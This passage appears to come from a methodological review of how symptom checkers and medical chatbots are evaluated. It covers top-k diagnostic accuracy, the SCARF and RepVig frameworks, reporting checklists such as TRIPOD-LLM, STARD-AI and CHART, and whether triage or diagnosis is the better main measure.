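The task is hard for doctors as well. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, Gräf and colleagues (2022) gave 33 doctors with experience in rheumatology the basic symptoms and history of 20 real patients, without examination findings or test results. The doctors put the right diagnosis first 32% of the time and among their first three 42% of the time. Ada did so 54% and 59% of the time. Its score was much higher than in the clinic study, probably in part because the 20 cases are a small and particular selection.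 As in the SymptomAI study, the doctors worked from information someone else had collected, so the comparison measures how well they diagnose without the tools they normally use to tell these diseases apart.

Emergency departments see a wider range of illnesses, and they also test many patients quickly. Fraser and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD Symptom Checkers, ChatGPT, and Physicians for Patients in an Emergency Department*, used the symptoms that 30 emergency patients had entered into Ada. They compared each tool's suggestions with the department's final diagnosis:

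| | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 63% |
| WebMD | 40% | 57% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 40% | 63% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 33% | 50% |
| Three doctors (average) | 47% | 69% |

Each patient accounts for more than three percentage points here, so the table isn't enough to rank the tools. For instance, a difference of two patients at top-1 doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4.

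Both chatbots are now several generations old, and the rheumatology results describe Ada as it was around 2020. SymptomAI and AMIE are the closest modern successors. Both use far better models, and SymptomAI's study included many more people. But neither study focused on clinically similar diseases or reported which diseases its chatbot confused. Google is making SymptomAI's conversations and the clinicians' ratings available to qualified researchers, with names removed. Researchers could count the most frequent confusions among the diagnosed cases, which include 153 respiratory and 105 heart and circulation cases, but it is too late to confirm those diagnoses with tests such as throat swabs.

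## What evaluation practice has agreed on

The methods that symptom checker evaluations share are mostly a matter of habit. In 2015, Semigran and colleagues scored whether the correct diagnosis came first and then whether it appeared in a longer part of the list, and later researchers mostly copied them. Written guidance came afterwards and mainly covers triage advice or how to report a study.

### The habit and its variations

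Top-1 accuracy is the most stable part. Of the ten studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed, nine measured diagnostic accuracy, and eight of those gave a top-1 figure. All eight also gave at least one figure for a longer list, but they chose different lengths:

| Values of k | Cases |
|---|---|
| 3 only | Hand clinic patients |
| 1, 3 | Eye vignettes |
| 1, 4 | Face and mouth pain vignettes |
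| 1, 5 | Inflammatory arthritis patients |
| 1, 3, 5 | Primary care vignettes |
| 1, 3, 10 | Patients with HIV or hepatitis C; Australian vignettes |
| 1, 3, 20 | Semigran's 45 vignettes |
| 1, 3, 5, 10 | Low-priority emergency patients |

Nine studies used eight different sets of values for k, and later work hasn't converged. Schmieding and colleagues used 1 and 10, while the abstract of the Boston clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues reports accuracy for the top 3 and for the whole list. A reader can therefore compare most studies on top-1 accuracy, but often on nothing else.

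Researchers also like to include doctors if they can recruit them. Precision, recall and F1 appear mainly in machine-learning papers on fixed lists of diseases, although Hammoud and the Babylon team also reported them for symptom checkers.

Matching rules and exclusions vary between studies as much as k does, but papers report them less prominently. Hammoud accepted umbrella names and related diseases. Schmieding and colleagues left out any vignette that a program couldn't assess, so each program was scored on its own set of cases, with a median of 39 out of 45. Only two programs, Everyday Health and Symptomate, came near the doctors' top-1 accuracy of 72.1%. Neither assessed all 45 cases, which Schmieding and colleagues warn may have inflated their scores.

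Regulators haven't imposed a method either. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, explain that most symptom checkers in Britain and the European Union were then Class I medical devices, whose makers certify their own products. They list 15 questions for the writers of a standard to answer, including how many vignettes to use, what the lowest acceptable accuracy is and how to compare a program's list with the reference diagnosis.

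Painter and colleagues make one argument about similar diseases, which is that rare diseases often share symptoms with common ones, so the ideal list for a vignette about a rare disease might not put that disease first. They would prefer to compare the whole list with a reference list. That would be fairer to a program that ranks by probability, but as with H-DDx, a whole-list score can hide whether the list includes the patient's own disease.

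### SCARF, step by step

The fullest written procedure is the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework, or SCARF, which Kopka and Feufel published in 2026. They combined the results of earlier studies on method, several of them their own. It has seven parts:

1. Evaluators define the use they want to test, such as deciding whether to seek care, and the people who will use the tool. They collect cases that represent that use, and two panels of physicians agree on the reference answers.
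2. They try the cases on a few symptom checkers and drop those that fail two statistical tests. At least 45 should remain.
3. At least two people enter every case into every symptom checker. They follow written rules and choose "not sure" when the vignette lacks the answer. The most frequent advice counts as the program's advice.
4. Evaluators sort the advice into emergency, non-emergency and self-care, report how often the testers agreed, and calculate a fixed set of scores.
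5. They interpret the results for the use they defined, and developers may improve the tool and test it again.
6. The best tools go to a study in which users make the decisions.
7. If that goes well, a clinical trial with real patients follows.

The fixed scores are overall accuracy, accuracy for each level of urgency, safety (how often the advice was urgent enough), inclination to overtriage (the share of errors that were too cautious) and comprehensiveness (how many cases the program could handle). Using all five can reveal weaknesses that a single score might hide. In Semigran's audit, for example, iTriage always advised emergency care. It would score perfectly on safety and on accuracy for emergencies, but its advice would be wrong for every non-emergency case.

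The minimum of 45 cases is a practical choice because one person can write and enter that many in a reasonable time. Kopka and Feufel acknowledge that no evidence exists on the best number. Other evaluations have used between three and 400 cases, according to Peven and colleagues. With 45 cases and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 15 points either way. A set of that size can also include only one case of most diseases.

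*Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, by Meczner and colleagues, provides the rules for entering cases. Testers may enter a symptom only if the vignette contains it, or if it is a synonym or broader category of one that does. When testers get different results, someone who doesn't know the reference answer checks each session against the vignette, and only faithful sessions count. These rules would stop a doctor from entering clues to a heart attack that aren't in the vignette. The majority vote in SCARF is less satisfactory because two testers who disagree have no majority.

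Kopka and Feufel designed SCARF for triage. They write that a study of diagnoses may also need other scores and a way to decide whether a diagnosis matches the reference, and SCARF covers neither. It therefore doesn't help evaluators choose k or the matching rule, which vary most between studies of diagnosis. Evaluators could still borrow SCARF's standard practice of reporting accuracy for each level of urgency, which is the same measure as recall for each class.

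### Cases from people who are still deciding

SCARF relies on the RepVig method for representative cases. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) collected 8,794 posts over two weeks in June 2023 from a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms and physicians reply. They drew posts at random and kept those that met their criteria until they had 45, with types of symptom in the same proportions as users enter into a symptom checker. They corrected typing errors and converted units but otherwise left the wording unchanged.

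Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models all had 1.5 to 2 times higher odds of giving correct triage advice on the new cases than on Semigran's, and some programs changed places in the ranking. Kopka and colleagues conclude that their sampling method should replace the fixed vignette set.

That is a good argument for using such a set to estimate average performance, but the set can't test how well a symptom checker distinguishes similar diseases. Only one of the 45 cases is about chest pain and only one is about upper respiratory symptoms, so the set can't contain both a heart attack and heartburn, or both strep throat and a viral sore throat. It also has no confirmed diagnoses, because Kopka and colleagues wanted people who were still deciding whether to seek care and excluded those who had already consulted a professional about their symptoms. Two physicians could judge from a post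 how urgently the writer needed care, but if they had to name the disease, they would face the same ambiguity as the symptom checker.

Kopka and colleagues accept that constructed vignettes remain useful for specific questions, such as whether an added symptom changes the result. Whether a symptom checker can distinguish two similar diseases is also such a question. Testing this requires matched cases that an evaluator has deliberately written or selected, along with a representative set for measuring average accuracy.

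Atypical cases, such as a heart attack that feels like heartburn, are a further gap. Kopka and Feufel list them among SCARF's open questions because a reliable reference answer is hard to establish.

### Which cases the statistics remove

The second part of SCARF comes from test theory, which psychologists and examiners use to choose good questions. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (Kopka and Feufel, 2024) applied it to the 45 RepVig cases with two measures. Item difficulty is the share of programs or people who solve a case, so a higher value means an easier case. Item-total correlation measures whether those who solve a case also tend to solve the others of the same urgency. Kopka and Feufel removed cases that nobody solved or that had a negative correlation, then kept those with the highest correlations within each type of symptom,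 which left 27 cases.

The reasoning is that a case is probably a poor measure of skill if weak programs solve it more often than strong ones, but similar diseases can also produce this pattern. In a hypothetical test, four programs each diagnose 45 cases, including one of strep throat and one of viral sore throat. For every sore throat, programs A and B rank the viral infection first, while C and D rank strep first.

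| Program | Right on the other 43 cases | Strep case | Viral case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | Right disease second | Right |
| B | 32 | Right disease second | Right |
| C | 24 | Right | Right disease second |
| D | 22 | Right | Right disease second |

The correlation between the programs' top-1 results on a case and their totals on the other 44 is −0.98 for the strep case and +0.98 for the viral one. The evaluator would therefore drop the strep case and keep the viral one, leaving A and B with a perfect record on sore throats. C and D got the strep case right only by luck, so the case doesn't measure general skill, as its correlation suggests. But none of the four programs can tell the two diseases apart, and an evaluator can see this only by keeping both cases.

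This example is extreme, and it uses a method for diagnoses that Kopka and Feufel tested on triage. In their data, six of the 45 cases had a negative correlation for symptom checkers. With only 13 programs, some of these could have occurred by chance.

SCARF relaxes one of the two rules by letting evaluators keep a case that no program solves, as long as physicians can solve it and it is clinically plausible. Dropping such a case would inflate the scores. This exception covers cases that every program gets wrong because of a shared weakness, but not the strep case above, which two programs solved. It also doesn't cover vignettes that leave the diagnosis open, because physicians reading the same text couldn't solve them either. For those, a reference answer that names both diseases is a better remedy.

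Kopka and Feufel checked the shorter 27-case set for symptom checkers by comparing each checker's scores on it with its scores on all 45 cases. The correlation for overall accuracy was 0.995. This is weaker support than it seems, because the 27 cases are among the 45 and were chosen using the same data. The shorter set also dropped one of the full set's only two emergencies, which had little effect on overall accuracy.

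This method of selecting cases didn't work for language models. Kopka and Feufel tested five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but could calculate a correlation for only 13 of the 45 cases because the models' results varied too little. They recommend keeping the full set of cases for language models, so for now the selection step matters little for chatbots.

### What the reporting checklists require

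Three broader documents, each the work of more people than SCARF, are checklists of what authors should report. They leave the choice of method largely to the researchers.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers health care studies and lists 19 main items. It "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate LLMs specifically". Authors have to define the outcome and the metrics, and report performance on metrics they specified in advance. If judging the outcome takes interpretation, they also have to describe the assessors' qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. Google's SymptomAI study would have no agreement to report because only one clinician judged each match.

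The January 2025 TRIPOD-LLM checklist has no item for results by disease or for a confusion matrix. One item covers the "presence/type of errors compared to gold standards", but it applies to tasks such as long-form question answering and summarisation, not classification. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM and gave top-k scores, but didn't report which diseases AMIE confused. A panel meets every three months to consider changes, so a later version could add an item for these results.

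More than 240 people helped produce STARD-AI, according to *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Item 30 is a cross tabulation of the tool's results against the reference standard, which is a confusion matrix. This suits a test for one disease, where the table has four cells. For a symptom checker that can name hundreds of diseases, the checklist doesn't specify how to shorten the table or which pairs of diseases to show.

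Item 26b is also relevant because it requires authors to report the distribution of alternative diagnoses among people without the target disease. This would let a reader of a study of an endometriosis checker see whether the non-cases had fibroids or merely urinary infections. Item 23, on error analysis, applies only if authors have done one. In one team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study of sound recordings, the cross tabulation has a page reference and the box for error analysis is empty.

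The third checklist, CHART, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, surveyed 531 people and agreed on 12 items. Item 7 covers the process for judging performance and the reference standard, which the glossary defines as the criteria for successful performance. Researchers who follow CHART should therefore disclose their matching rule, but they may still count stable angina as a match for unstable angina.

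### Should triage replace diagnosis as the main score?

Kopka and Feufel chose triage as SCARF's main outcome because they think it is the most useful information for a layperson. Wallace and colleagues agree, partly because many diseases need tests that a symptom checker can't run. Another reason to favor triage is that the advice can be right even when a program confuses similar diseases. A program that can't tell heartburn from a heart attack can still send everyone with new chest pain to an emergency department, which is the right advice for both. Confusing one mild viral infection with another often makes no difference to the advice either.

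Diagnostic scores are a poor substitute for measuring triage directly. Schmieding and colleagues analysed their own audit and two earlier ones, and found that the triage advice was wrong in 38%, 38% and 46% of the cases in which a program had put the right disease first. Top-1 accuracy explained at most 18% of the variation in triage accuracy between programs, and almost none in two of the three audits. Between 2015 and 2020, median top-1 accuracy on the same vignettes rose from 35.5% to 45.5%, while the median program's recall for emergencies fell from 85.7% to 51.9%. The two samples contained largely different programs, but the fall is too large for better diagnoses to be taken as evidence of safety.

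A single triage score can also hide this. Median triage accuracy fell only slightly over the same period, from 59.1% to 55.8%, because programs that missed more emergencies also raised fewer false alarms. Evaluations should report triage results separately for each level of urgency, just as they should report diagnostic results for each disease.

Triage does not remove the problem of similar diseases either, because someone still has to set the right level of urgency for each vignette. Suppose a vignette written as a case of heartburn describes new chest pain. If physicians set the urgency based on the diagnosis, the reference answer may be self-care, and a program that advises emergency care is marked wrong for overtriage. If they set it based on what the patient could know, the reference answer is emergency care and the same advice is correct. Evaluators should use the second approach,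 since the patient has to decide without a diagnosis.

When similar diseases need different levels of care, as stable and unstable angina do, a triage score can detect harmful confusions between them, but only if the vignettes include such cases and the levels are fine enough to separate them. SCARF's three levels group a patient who needs a doctor today with one who can wait for weeks. Kopka and Feufel suggest repeating the analysis with the urgent cases treated as a separate level or counted as emergencies.

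Triage accuracy misses some confusions between diseases, however detailed the triage levels are. Major depression and bipolar disorder need different treatment, but both can lead to the advice "see a doctor". A doctor who takes a full history may correct the mistake, unless the program's list has already influenced them. Many users also want the diagnosis itself. Hammoud cites a survey in which more than 76% of patients used symptom checkers solely for self-diagnosis. If a tool mainly outputs a list of diseases, measuring only triage accuracy would leave most of what users read untested.
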